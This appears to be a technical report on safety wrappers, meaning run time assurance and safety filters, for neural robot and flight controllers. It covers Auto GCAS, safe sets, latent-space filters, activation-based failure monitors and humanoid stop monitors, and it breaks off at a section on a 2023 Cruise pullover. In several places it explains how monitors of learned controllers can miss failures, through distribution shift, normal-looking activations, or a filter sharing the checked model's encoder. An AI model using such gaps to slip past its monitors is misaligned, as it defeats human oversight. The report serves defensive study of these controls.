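# Safety wrappers for neural controllers whose computation is only partly understood

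## What a safety wrapper is and what "partly understood" means

A safety wrapper is a layer around a controller that nobody has proved safe. It monitors the controlled system and limits or replaces commands that could lead to harm. Engineers have built such layers for several decades under names including run time assurance, safety filtering and sandboxing. The controller may be a human operator, complicated conventional software, or a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples and whose workings even its developers only partly understand.

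A flight over Arizona on 5 May 2016 shows the parts of a wrapper at work. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the turn became a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts the fall at more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying a second aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level, pulled it up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness and also pulled on the stick, but the system had already activated, according to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

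### The parts of a wrapper

The aircraft in this story is the *plant*, the thing under control. The student was the *primary controller*, the component that normally issues the commands. A *monitor* watches for trouble: in Auto GCAS it continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares the prediction with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. The *intervention rule* fixes the moment at which the primary controller loses authority, which here is the instant the predicted path touches the profile. What takes over is the *fallback*, a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to check in advance. For the F-16 it is an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft will clear the ground, after which the pilot has control again. (Hobbs and colleagues class this as a Simplex design, one that switches outright from a complex controller to a simple verified one.)

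The voice warnings and radio calls had no effect because they relied on the pilot to act, and he was the part of the system that had failed. The fallback did not depend on him, and the monitor needed no information about him. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's developer, Lockheed Martin, lists the inputs as navigation data, aircraft performance and digital terrain data, and the protection is the same whether the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious.

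Hobbs and colleagues state this independence in general form. They treat the wrapper as a function that takes the plant's current state $x$ and the primary controller's desired command, $u_{\text{des}}$, and returns the command sent to the plant, $u_{\text{act}}$. The wrapper must keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as possible. If such a wrapper is verified and the plant starts in a safe set (roughly, states from which some available control can keep it within the constraints indefinitely), the plant stays in that set for *every* $u_{\text{des}}$, so it does not matter where the commands come from. The Robotarium, a laboratory where remote users upload code to drive a swarm of small robots, works this way. Its operators do not verify the uploaded programs. They treat each one as a black box and adjust its commands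 just enough to stop the robots colliding.

This independence means that the guarantee rests on the model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues say that real systems deviate from their models and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. It depends just as much on the wrapper's own sensors. If the inertial navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so further checks have to block the manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem is faulty. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a wrapper does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller, and that designers should use a simple controller without a wrapper where that would meet the requirements.

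Auto GCAS has a good record. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the system, and neither includes the crashes, if any, that it failed to prevent. Still, the tests provide a large body of evidence for one well-characterised aircraft and one manoeuvre.

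Unlike a neural network, a pilot can get annoyed by a safety system and turn it off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order, and they let the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. They had a practical reason to avoid interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So in a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still just scrape the ground, and they did not count any later activation as a nuisance. A designer can give a network no way to switch the wrapper off, but the people who run the robot can still do so, and frequent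 false alarms would presumably annoy them much as they would annoy pilots.

### Why having the weights is not enough

A neural controller turns an observation into a command through a series of layers. In the simplest design, layer $k$ computes

$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the observation (the pixels of a camera image, say), $W_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers fixed by training, and $\sigma$ is a simple operation such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer's output is the command. The trained numbers are the network's weights. The intermediate vectors $h_k$, which change with every input, are its *activations*.

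Many of the controllers in this report are *vision-language-action policies*, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies one called π0.5, which also takes readings of the robot's own position as input and outputs a short sequence of upcoming movements at a time. Its layers are more complicated than the formula above, with each one adding a correction to the vector it receives, but the controller is still a long chain of arithmetic in which no number is labelled "bowl" or "stop".

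Anyone who holds a neural controller's weights can compute its command for any given observation, but this does not tell them what it will do for observations they have not tried. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. In a hand-written controller, an engineer can read a line of code that applies the brakes below a certain distance and see that it covers every case below that distance. A learned policy usually has no such line. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out that a learned policy's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data rather than explicit rules, which makes it hard to write a human constraint into its decision process.

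Control adds a further difficulty because each command moves the robot and changes the next image, so small errors can build up over a long task. Even a good explanation of single commands would not be enough to predict where the robot ends up after several hundred of them.

The practical result is sensitivity to *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a network or monitor is used and those in which it was trained or calibrated. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) points to vision-language-action policies that perform very well on standard benchmarks but fail sharply when the camera moves or the robot starts from a different position. Moving the camera doesn't change the weights, and reading them beforehand would not have shown where the policies would fail.

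### Three kinds of knowledge

"Partly understanding" such a system can mean knowing something about the plant, about what the network outputs for a range of inputs, or about how it computes those outputs. Someone can know a lot about one of these and very little about another.

Knowing the plant means knowing how its state changes under a given command. Control engineers write this as an equation of motion, $\dot{x} = F(x, u)$. When they know the equation only roughly, they add a disturbance $w$ with known bounds and design for the worst value it could take. The designers of Auto GCAS handled partial knowledge similarly. Its elevation data has limited resolution and accuracy, so they added buffers to the terrain profile, and a recovery begins when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain. Sometimes much less is known about the plant. Ramnauth and colleagues apply the wrapper idea to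 conversational software for small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools, using a second model to check each candidate reply and filter or redirect it. The plant here is an exchange with a person, and because no one has an equation of motion for that, they claim no absolute formal guarantee.

Knowing a network's *input-output behaviour* means knowing that its commands have some property for observations in some region. A proof can establish this for every point in the region. Hobbs and colleagues cite tools that attempt such proofs, but note that learned controllers are often too complex for a rigorous result. More often, people have test results. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, and ran their monitoring experiments on the six where its success rate was not negligible. The results show when the policy succeeds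 and fails on those six tasks in that simulator, but they don't cover other tasks or a different kitchen.

Knowing the *internal computation* means knowing what the activations represent and how the command depends on them. Ahmed and colleagues give an example of what this could add, in which a robot's gripper closes just short of a bowl. An outside observer can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or mistimed the closure. If the activations carry a signal for an upcoming closure but none for the gripper being near the bowl, the second explanation is better.

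People look for such signals with two main tools. A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate a chosen quantity from the activations. In the linear case it is only a weighted sum, $w^\top z + b$, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use one to estimate how much of a task remains. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without a chosen quantity. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned collection,

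$$z \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i \quad \text{with most } \alpha_i = 0,$$

and these directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because a network appears to represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes parts of many.

Researchers disagree about how partial this knowledge is. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues had earlier found at most one in ten features in such policies to be general. The rest respond to a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and in a policy called OpenVLA fewer than one feature in two hundred was general. Ahmed and colleagues think this result reflects how the earlier team fitted and named the features. They obtain many general features by fitting the autoencoder to each part of the input separately and keeping a name only if it holds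 on new episodes. They also test whether the network uses a feature, because a quantity can be recoverable from the activations without affecting the command. In OpenVLA, they held single features at a high value while the robot ran. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. This is good evidence about those twelve features, but it falls far short of explaining how the policy as a whole chooses a movement.

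The standard measure for activation-based monitors is *AUROC*, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not determine what score should trigger the alarm. Distribution shift affects monitors as well as policies. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an activation-based version of an earlier monitor, FAIL-Detect, its AUROC was 0.904 after training on all six tasks and 0.634 on tasks left out of its training. Another monitor, SAFE, which learned from labelled failures, dropped only from 0.930 to 0.896 in the same comparison. The loss can therefore be small or severe, and it would be hard to predict which.

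### What each protection depends on

Every design below raises the question of which protections hold whatever the network computes and which hold only if someone's account of that computation is right. One way to sort the protections is to imagine replacing the network with a generator of random commands. A filter that checks every command against a sound model of the plant keeps its guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the network. A proof about the network's outputs over some region does not carry over, because it applies only to one particular set of weights. However, the proof does not require anyone to interpret those weights. It requires only that the arithmetic is right and that the observations stay inside the region.

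An activation monitor provides weaker assurance. Its builders measured a link between certain activations and certain failures on past runs, and its alarm is informative only if that link still holds on the current run. The network could fail while those activations look normal.

Such a monitor can still be useful, but this affects where it can safely be placed. Suppose a probe slows a robot down early, while a filter behind it still checks every command against the plant model. An error in the probe may then delay the robot or miss an early warning, but the filter's guarantee still holds. If only the probe can trigger the fallback, the same error can cause a collision.

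## Defining the states the wrapper must keep the system in

A filter that works for any network needs an exact description of the states it has to keep the plant in. Engineers start from the safety rules and write each one as a function of the state that must never become negative. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft in formation at the same altitude, which must stay at least 30 metres apart. With the leader at $(x_L, y_L)$ and the wingman at $(x_W, y_W)$, the rule becomes

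$$\varphi(x) = \sqrt{(x_L - x_W)^2 + (y_L - y_W)^2} - 30 \ge 0.$$

The *constraint set* contains the states that satisfy every such rule at this moment. A wrapper that checked only whether the plant was in this set would often act too late. For example, the wingman could be 31 metres from the leader, which is still in the constraint set, but closing so quickly that no turn, climb or descent could prevent a violation.

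### Safe sets and the viability kernel

The wrapper therefore needs a smaller set that the plant can stay in. A set $C$ is *forward invariant* under a controller if every path that starts in it remains in it:

$$x(t_0) \in C \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A *safe set* is a part of the constraint set that some available control can make forward invariant. The limits of the brakes, engines and motors determine which controls are available. A safe set also depends on the controller, so a state that is safe under one fallback can be unsafe under a weaker one. The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any available control can achieve, and no wrapper can prevent a violation once the plant is outside it.

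A vehicle driving straight at a wall is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed towards it, and suppose it can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. The constraint set is every state with $d \ge 0$. Braking fully from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so an approaching vehicle is in the viability kernel when

$$v^2 \le 2d.$$

At a distance of 8, this gives $v^2 \le 16$, or a speed of at most 4. A vehicle at the same distance with a speed of 5 can no longer avoid the wall. If it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall 2 time units later at a speed of 3. A monitor that checked only for contact would detect no problem until then.

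The boundary of the kernel leaves no room for error. Write $h = 2d - v^2$, so that the boundary is where $h = 0$. A result called Nagumo's theorem says, under mild conditions, that a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is never decreasing on the boundary. If the vehicle brakes at rate $b$, then $d$ falls at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $b$, which gives

$$\dot h = -2v + 2vb = -2v(1 - b).$$

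With $b = 1$ this is zero, and the vehicle follows the boundary until it stops at the wall. With $b = 0.8$ it is negative, and the vehicle leaves the safe set immediately.

A designer who is unsure of the brakes has to compute the set for the worst case. Suppose that a time $\tau$ passes between the decision to brake and the braking itself, that the vehicle accelerates at rate $a$ in the meantime, and that the brakes then deliver $b$. The vehicle stops in time if

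$$v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b} \le d.$$

At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed depends on these assumptions as follows.

| Delay $\tau$ | Acceleration during the delay $a$ | Braking $b$ | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.06 |
| 0 | none | 0.8 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.73 |

The delay lowers the limit by 0.47 if the vehicle holds its speed and by twice that if it accelerates. If nobody understands the neural controller, the designer has to assume that the vehicle accelerates. A designer who could prove that the network never accelerates this close to a wall could raise the limit from 3.06 to 3.53. So knowledge of the network can enlarge the safe set, but the guarantee for the extra states then depends on that knowledge being right.

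If every assumption takes its worst value, the speed limit falls by about a third, and a wrapper built on the resulting smaller safe set will interrupt the network more often. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the volume of the safe set as one measure of how intrusive a wrapper is. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between two settings. The normal setting has margins adequate for most flying, and the second has smaller margins for flight close to the ground, which give less protection.

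### Computing the set beforehand or checking it during operation

The formula for the wall defines an *explicit* safe set. Engineers derive it in advance, and the wrapper only has to plug in the current distance and speed. For more complicated plants, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps decreasing under a given controller, or solve numerically for the set's boundary on a grid of states.

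Both methods become difficult as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the vehicle and the wall, but $10^{28}$ for a robot arm with seven joints, each with a position and a speed. Lyapunov functions avoid the grid but tend to give sets that are too small. Hobbs and colleagues show this for a mass on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse inside the square of allowed states. The ellipse is a valid safe set, but it omits many states from which the mass would also stay within its limits.

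An *implicit* safe set has no formula for its boundary. The wrapper takes the current state, simulates the fallback from there, and accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no rule. No simulation can run forever, so the path also has to end in a *backup set*, a small safe set that the designer already knows. If $\phi(t; x)$ is the state after running the fallback from $x$ for time $t$, the two conditions are

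$$\phi(t; x) \in C_{\text{constraint}} \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \qquad \phi(T; x) \in C_{\text{backup}}.$$

For a ground vehicle, the backup set can be every state in which it is stopped and clear of obstacles. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so designers may use a circle that it can fly indefinitely. A spacecraft near another one can use orbits that keep a safe distance without thrust, so it doesn't run out of fuel while it waits.

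Auto GCAS is an implicit design. Simulating one manoeuvre is usually feasible even where mapping the whole safe set is not, and if an obstacle moves, the wrapper only has to update the simulation. But predictions of a long recovery are more sensitive to noise, and a simulation that checks separate moments could miss a violation between them. The method also accepts only states from which its particular fallback works. A vehicle that could swerve past an obstacle might be in the viability kernel and still fail a test that simulates braking in a straight line.

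Designers can combine the two approaches. The larger the backup set they compute beforehand, the shorter the simulation has to be. Both approaches are only as reliable as the equations of motion they use, and a controller that optimises hard may drive the plant into states where those equations are wrong.

### When the state is only an estimate

So far we have assumed that the wrapper has the exact state, but a real wrapper has to rely on sensors. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) says that a filter which ignores measurement noise or estimation error cannot in general guarantee safety. In the wall example, if the vehicle appears to be at distance 8 but could be at distance 7, its speed must not exceed $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$. If the speed reading could also be 0.2 too low, the wrapper has to act at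 an indicated speed of 3.54. A filter that treated both readings as exact would allow an indicated speed of 4.

Brunke and colleagues combine the filter with an observer, a program that estimates the state from noisy measurements and carries a bound on its own error. In simplified form the bound changes from one time step to the next as

$$\bar e_{k+1} = \rho\, \bar e_k + \sigma, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

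where $\sigma$ covers the worst new disturbance. Old errors fade and new ones enter, so the bound settles at $\sigma/(1-\rho)$. The filter then tightens the constraints by enough that the true state satisfies them wherever it lies within the bound. The resulting guarantee holds for an arbitrary controller. However, Brunke and colleagues demonstrated it only on a simulated mass on a spring, and it needs an equation for how the state produces the measurements, with bounded noise. That is reasonable for a sensor on a joint. Nobody has such an equation for a camera image of a cluttered room.

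When the wrapper itself uses a neural network to find obstacles, testing can replace the missing equation. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) start with a trained network that draws boxes around the obstacles it detects. They sample rooms, 400 for example, where they know the obstacles' locations. For each room, they find the smallest enlargement of the boxes that covers every obstacle from every viewpoint. They then choose an enlargement big enough for all but a small fraction of the rooms. If the planner keeps the robot out of the enlarged boxes, the chance of a collision in a new room is at most a chosen $\epsilon$.

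The requirement of covering obstacles from *every* viewpoint is there because larger boxes change the robot's route, and a new route gives the network new views on which it may fail. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the error over viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms the averaging method missed obstacles more often than its limit allowed at every limit they tried, while theirs stayed within its own. (In practice they check a fixed sample of viewpoints, since there are infinitely many.)

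This guarantee is weaker than the one for the wall. It allows failure in a fraction $\epsilon$ of rooms, and it requires that new rooms resemble the sampled ones statistically, that obstacles do not move, and that the robot knows its own position. Nobody has to interpret the obstacle detector, but the guarantee holds only for that detector, so anyone who retrains it has to repeat the calibration.

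### Learning a safe set from recordings

Some plants have no usable equations. For example, a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but it is hard to write equations for how soft plastic, loose sweets and a gripper move together. People can recognise a spill when they see one. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use this ability to build a safe set from recordings.

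They first train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given action. An encoder compresses the current images into a vector $z$, the latent state, and a second part of the model predicts the next latent state $z'$ for each action $a$. People label the recorded images as failures or not, and a small classifier learns from those labels a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative in failure. The last step is to find the states from which failure is inevitable. Nakamura and colleagues define a value

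$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

which is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from $z$ onwards if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means that it is bound to fail. For the vehicle and the wall, with distance as the margin and positions beyond the wall counted as negative, $V = d - v^2/2$ while the vehicle is approaching, which gives the same safe set as before.

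The latent state in the sweets experiment has about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning, using trial and error inside the world model's predictions. The same training produces a fallback, the action with the highest value. The wrapper switches to it whenever the network's next command would bring the predicted value below a threshold.

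The first test used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter, which had only images and the car's heading, wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which an exact controller avoids it. A comparison filter trained with the same learning method, but given the true state and equations, succeeded from 246. Switching to images therefore preserved most of the accuracy. The comparison filter's four failures show that approximating $V$ was enough to break a guarantee that should have covered all 250 states, even with perfect knowledge of the plant.

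In the real experiment, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the robot picking up a bag of Skittles and spilling some. Nakamura and colleagues ran the filter on a policy they had deliberately trained to lift the bag by its closed end. In 15 runs with the filter and 15 without, the filter cut the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%. Of the four runs that still failed, three lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The samples are small, but the difference for the bad policy is large.

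The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to override the movement but could not stop the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar objects, but that the predictions of how they would move were wrong.

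The same filter worked without retraining for a person steering the arm and for both policies, so it is still independent of the primary controller. But forward invariance of the real plant is no longer guaranteed. Even if the learning had found $V$ exactly, the filter would keep the robot out of failure only as the world model represents it, which doesn't guarantee that the sweets stay in the bag. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

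### Treating ignorance as a failure

Errors in a world model are especially dangerous when they hide a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which the training recordings never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen there, the car jumped to a safe place outside the region in the next predicted image. A filter trained on such predictions would treat the region as safe.

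Their remedy is to class a transition as a failure if the model has too little experience of it. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement, $u$, in a way that separates lack of data from ordinary randomness. The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant, so it turns negative either in a known failure or when the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The value then accounts for both, and the fallback steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot gets into them.

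In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter was much more intrusive than the earlier one, replacing 37.7% of actions rather than 7.2% and leaving 8% of runs unfinished rather than 1%. On balance it was worthwhile here, since it raised the share of runs that finished safely from 68% with the earlier filter to 72%.

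The filter's ability to recognise unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold. On a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to limit how often a score exceeds a threshold. The resulting statistical guarantee limits how often the filter wrongly flags transitions like those in the training data as unfamiliar, but not how often it lets a dangerous unfamiliar transition pass. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only one component of the filter, and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

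More data would not help if the encoder discards information that the safety rule depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that these methods rely on the assumption that the latent state contains this information. Suppose the encoder gives the same $z$ to a bag about to spill and a bag that is secure. Any filter that works from $z$ then has to allow both or refuse both, so it will be either unsafe or too cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares using safety labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder trained only on safety. The last two can push an encoder to keep the information the rule depends on. The rule also has to be chosen in advance, and a new rule normally means computing a new value. *AnySafe*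 (2025) reduces that work by training one filter for many possible rules, so that an operator can specify a failure at run time by supplying an image of it.

### Safe sets for conversations

A language model that talks to people or buys things for them has an even less tractable plant, which includes its users' beliefs and later actions. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the safe set to such systems in theory. In one of its examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. As with the vehicle and the wall, the chatbot must act before anything has visibly gone wrong, and here it would be enough to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

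Bajcsy and Fisac define the safe set over the model's internal state $z$, for example its encoding of the conversation so far. A state is safe if the model has some way of acting that avoids failure for every human response within an assumed range. A wider range covers more of what people might do but makes the model more cautious. They prove that if the safety monitor is accurate, the starting state is safe, and people's responses stay within the assumed range, a filter keeps $z$ out of the failure set for any task policy.

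Their failure set, however, contains the internal states in which the model *infers* that something may have gone wrong. They distinguish it from the true failure set, which contains the states in which a person has come to harm and which the model generally cannot observe. They offer a few exchanges with GPT-4, which they call anecdotal, as evidence that a model could infer common-sense hazards. They leave building and testing such a filter to future work.

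This makes the guarantee depend on the network's internal computation again. In the Skittles experiment, the filter's world model was separate from the policies it guarded, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac propose taking $z$ from the encoder of the same model whose replies the filter checks. If that encoder doesn't represent the bowl as metal, the model may give a dangerous reply and the filter may approve it for the same reason. The child could then be hurt while $z$ stayed outside the inferred failure set, which would not contradict the theorem.

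## Choosing a fallback and reducing function in steps

A wrapper can let the network act freely only in states from which the fallback still works. The choice of fallback therefore determines how much freedom the network has, and a bad choice can cause the harm that the wrapper is meant to prevent.

A fallback must work from every state in which a person or a monitor may trigger it. It must bring the plant, in time, to a state that the plant can hold until someone resolves the problem, and it must not rely on the component whose failure triggered it. Engineers can check these requirements without knowing how the network computes its commands, although the network affects which states the plant gets into.

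### What it takes to hold a safe state

A stopped car is the easiest backup set to hold, since it needs only its brakes. An aircraft that circles at speed $v$ and bank angle $\theta$ needs room for a radius of

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta},$$

so at 100 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees it needs a clear circle about 3.5 kilometres across. It also needs working engines and flight controls, and it can stay there only as long as its fuel lasts.

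A spacecraft's thrust-free orbit around another one, the target, is harder to hold. Let $x$ be the spacecraft's distance above the target, $y$ its distance ahead of it, and $n$ the angular rate of the target's circular orbit. In the equations that Hobbs and colleagues use, the spacecraft is on such an orbit if $\dot x = \tfrac{n}{2}y$ and $\dot y = -2nx$. Its path is the ellipse

$$x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}y^2 = b^2,$$

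on which its distance from the target varies between $b$ and $2b$. Any $b$ above the minimum allowed distance is safe. However, the two speed conditions have to hold exactly. By the same equations, an error of one millimetre per second in $\dot y$ makes the ellipse drift by about 16 metres during a 90-minute orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that many such sets have no volume, so that the smallest disturbance takes the plant out of them. They recommend a controller that draws the plant back, or a larger safe region around the set.

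The plant also has to be able to reach the holding state. Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre for the F-16, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. Adding manoeuvres increases the number of states from which at least one will work, and the wrapper can wait to intervene until the last workable one is about to become unavailable. But engineers have to verify each manoeuvre, and pilots trust a familiar one more.

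Some states have no acceptable fallback. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. If the aircraft is too slow, the system must tell the pilot that the protection is unavailable. Withholding the recovery is better than attempting a manoeuvre that could make things worse, but it leaves gaps in coverage that designers must account for.

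It is hard to check that a fallback does not depend on the failed component. Hobbs and colleagues suggest watching for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows a component is still running, and for readings outside a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor or an absurd value, but a sensor stuck on a plausible value would pass both.

### When stopping is unsafe

The usual emergency stop on an industrial robot cuts the power to its motors. A two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore studied a stop that is itself a controlled movement. Their fallback is a learned policy that brings a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to a stable upright stance with its arms in a set position. They define the value of a state as

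$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the stance in time without failing} \mid \text{the stop begins in } x),$$

where failing means falling, hitting something or exceeding a joint limit.

The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. Sun and colleagues simulated the fallback stop from states at many moments of the task. The stop failed from about 28% of states sampled evenly along simulated runs, and from 35% of states recorded on the real robot, though the stop itself was still simulated. An operator who pressed the button at a random moment would have had roughly a one in three chance of causing a failure.

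Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or placing the object. In the typical failure, its legs stayed still and an arm hit something on the way to the final position. Sun and colleagues had trained the fallback without information about the surroundings, so it moved the arms the same way whether or not the cart was there.

They then trained a small network to estimate $V_{\text{stop}}$ while the robot works. To save simulation time, they sampled more densely in the parts of each run where the estimates had been poor. On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also wrongly classed as unsafe 30.0% of the states from which a stop would succeed. In simulation, it was much less reliable on a grippier floor, where the share of unsafe states it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Unsafe states also became more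 common, rising from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total, because the robot tipped over when its feet could no longer slip a little.

Sun and colleagues say their monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial grade for how reliably a safety function must work. They base this on a setting that recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. The claim seems premature, since the real-robot result was lower and the grade covers the whole safety function, including sensors and hardware.

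Such a monitor is also difficult to use, because a low value means that the stop is likely to fail. A wrapper that waits for a low value before stopping the robot therefore stops it too late. It has to stop the robot while the value is still high, or first do something else, such as withdraw the arm from the cart. Sun and colleagues propose, as future work, a recovery policy that returns the robot to a stoppable state before the stop begins.

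*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a walking G1 humanoid robot that gets pushed. The fallback is a learned balancing policy, and a monitor estimates how close the robot would come to standing still and upright within the next three seconds if that policy took over now. To find training examples near the limits of recovery, the researchers trained another policy to drive the simulated robot into unfamiliar states while avoiding those already known to be unrecoverable. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states in a difficult test set that the monitor recognised rose from 67% to 89%. The wrapper treats any state that remains unfamiliar as unrecoverable and switches to the fallback.

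Feng and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated trials at each level of disturbance, with a healthy walking policy and with one they had degraded with noisy and missing observations. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a fall and the share in which the monitor triggered the fallback.

| Longest push (s) | Healthy: falls without monitor | Healthy: falls with monitor | Healthy: fallback triggered | Degraded: falls without monitor | Degraded: falls with monitor | Degraded: fallback triggered |
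|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% | 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.20 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 43.6% | 16.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.30 | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

For the healthy policy under the longest pushes, the fallback took over about six times for every fall it prevented. The monitor predicted every fall, so the remaining falls happened despite a warning. A stronger balancing policy would probably help more here than a more sensitive monitor. With the degraded policy, the wrapper prevented far more falls, but it took over in more than nine trials out of ten, so the robot was rarely left to do its task.

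The faults in this experiment applied to the walking policy. On a real robot, a broken sensor could also give wrong readings to the monitor and the balancing policy, and then the fallback would no longer be independent of the failure. The hardware evidence is also only qualitative.

Both fallbacks are neural networks that nobody has proved safe, so the evidence that they are safe is statistical. A wrapper can also check an unverified fallback at run time. The two monitors depend on the primary controller to different degrees. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on the states that one policy visits during one task, and a new policy could visit different states. Feng and colleagues explored more widely because they want a monitor that works for any task policy.

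### The Cruise pullover

For a car, pulling over to the roadside is often a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane. Sun and colleagues give it as an example of a *minimum-risk condition*, the state a system should reach when it can no longer operate normally. But pulling over can also go wrong, as it did in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

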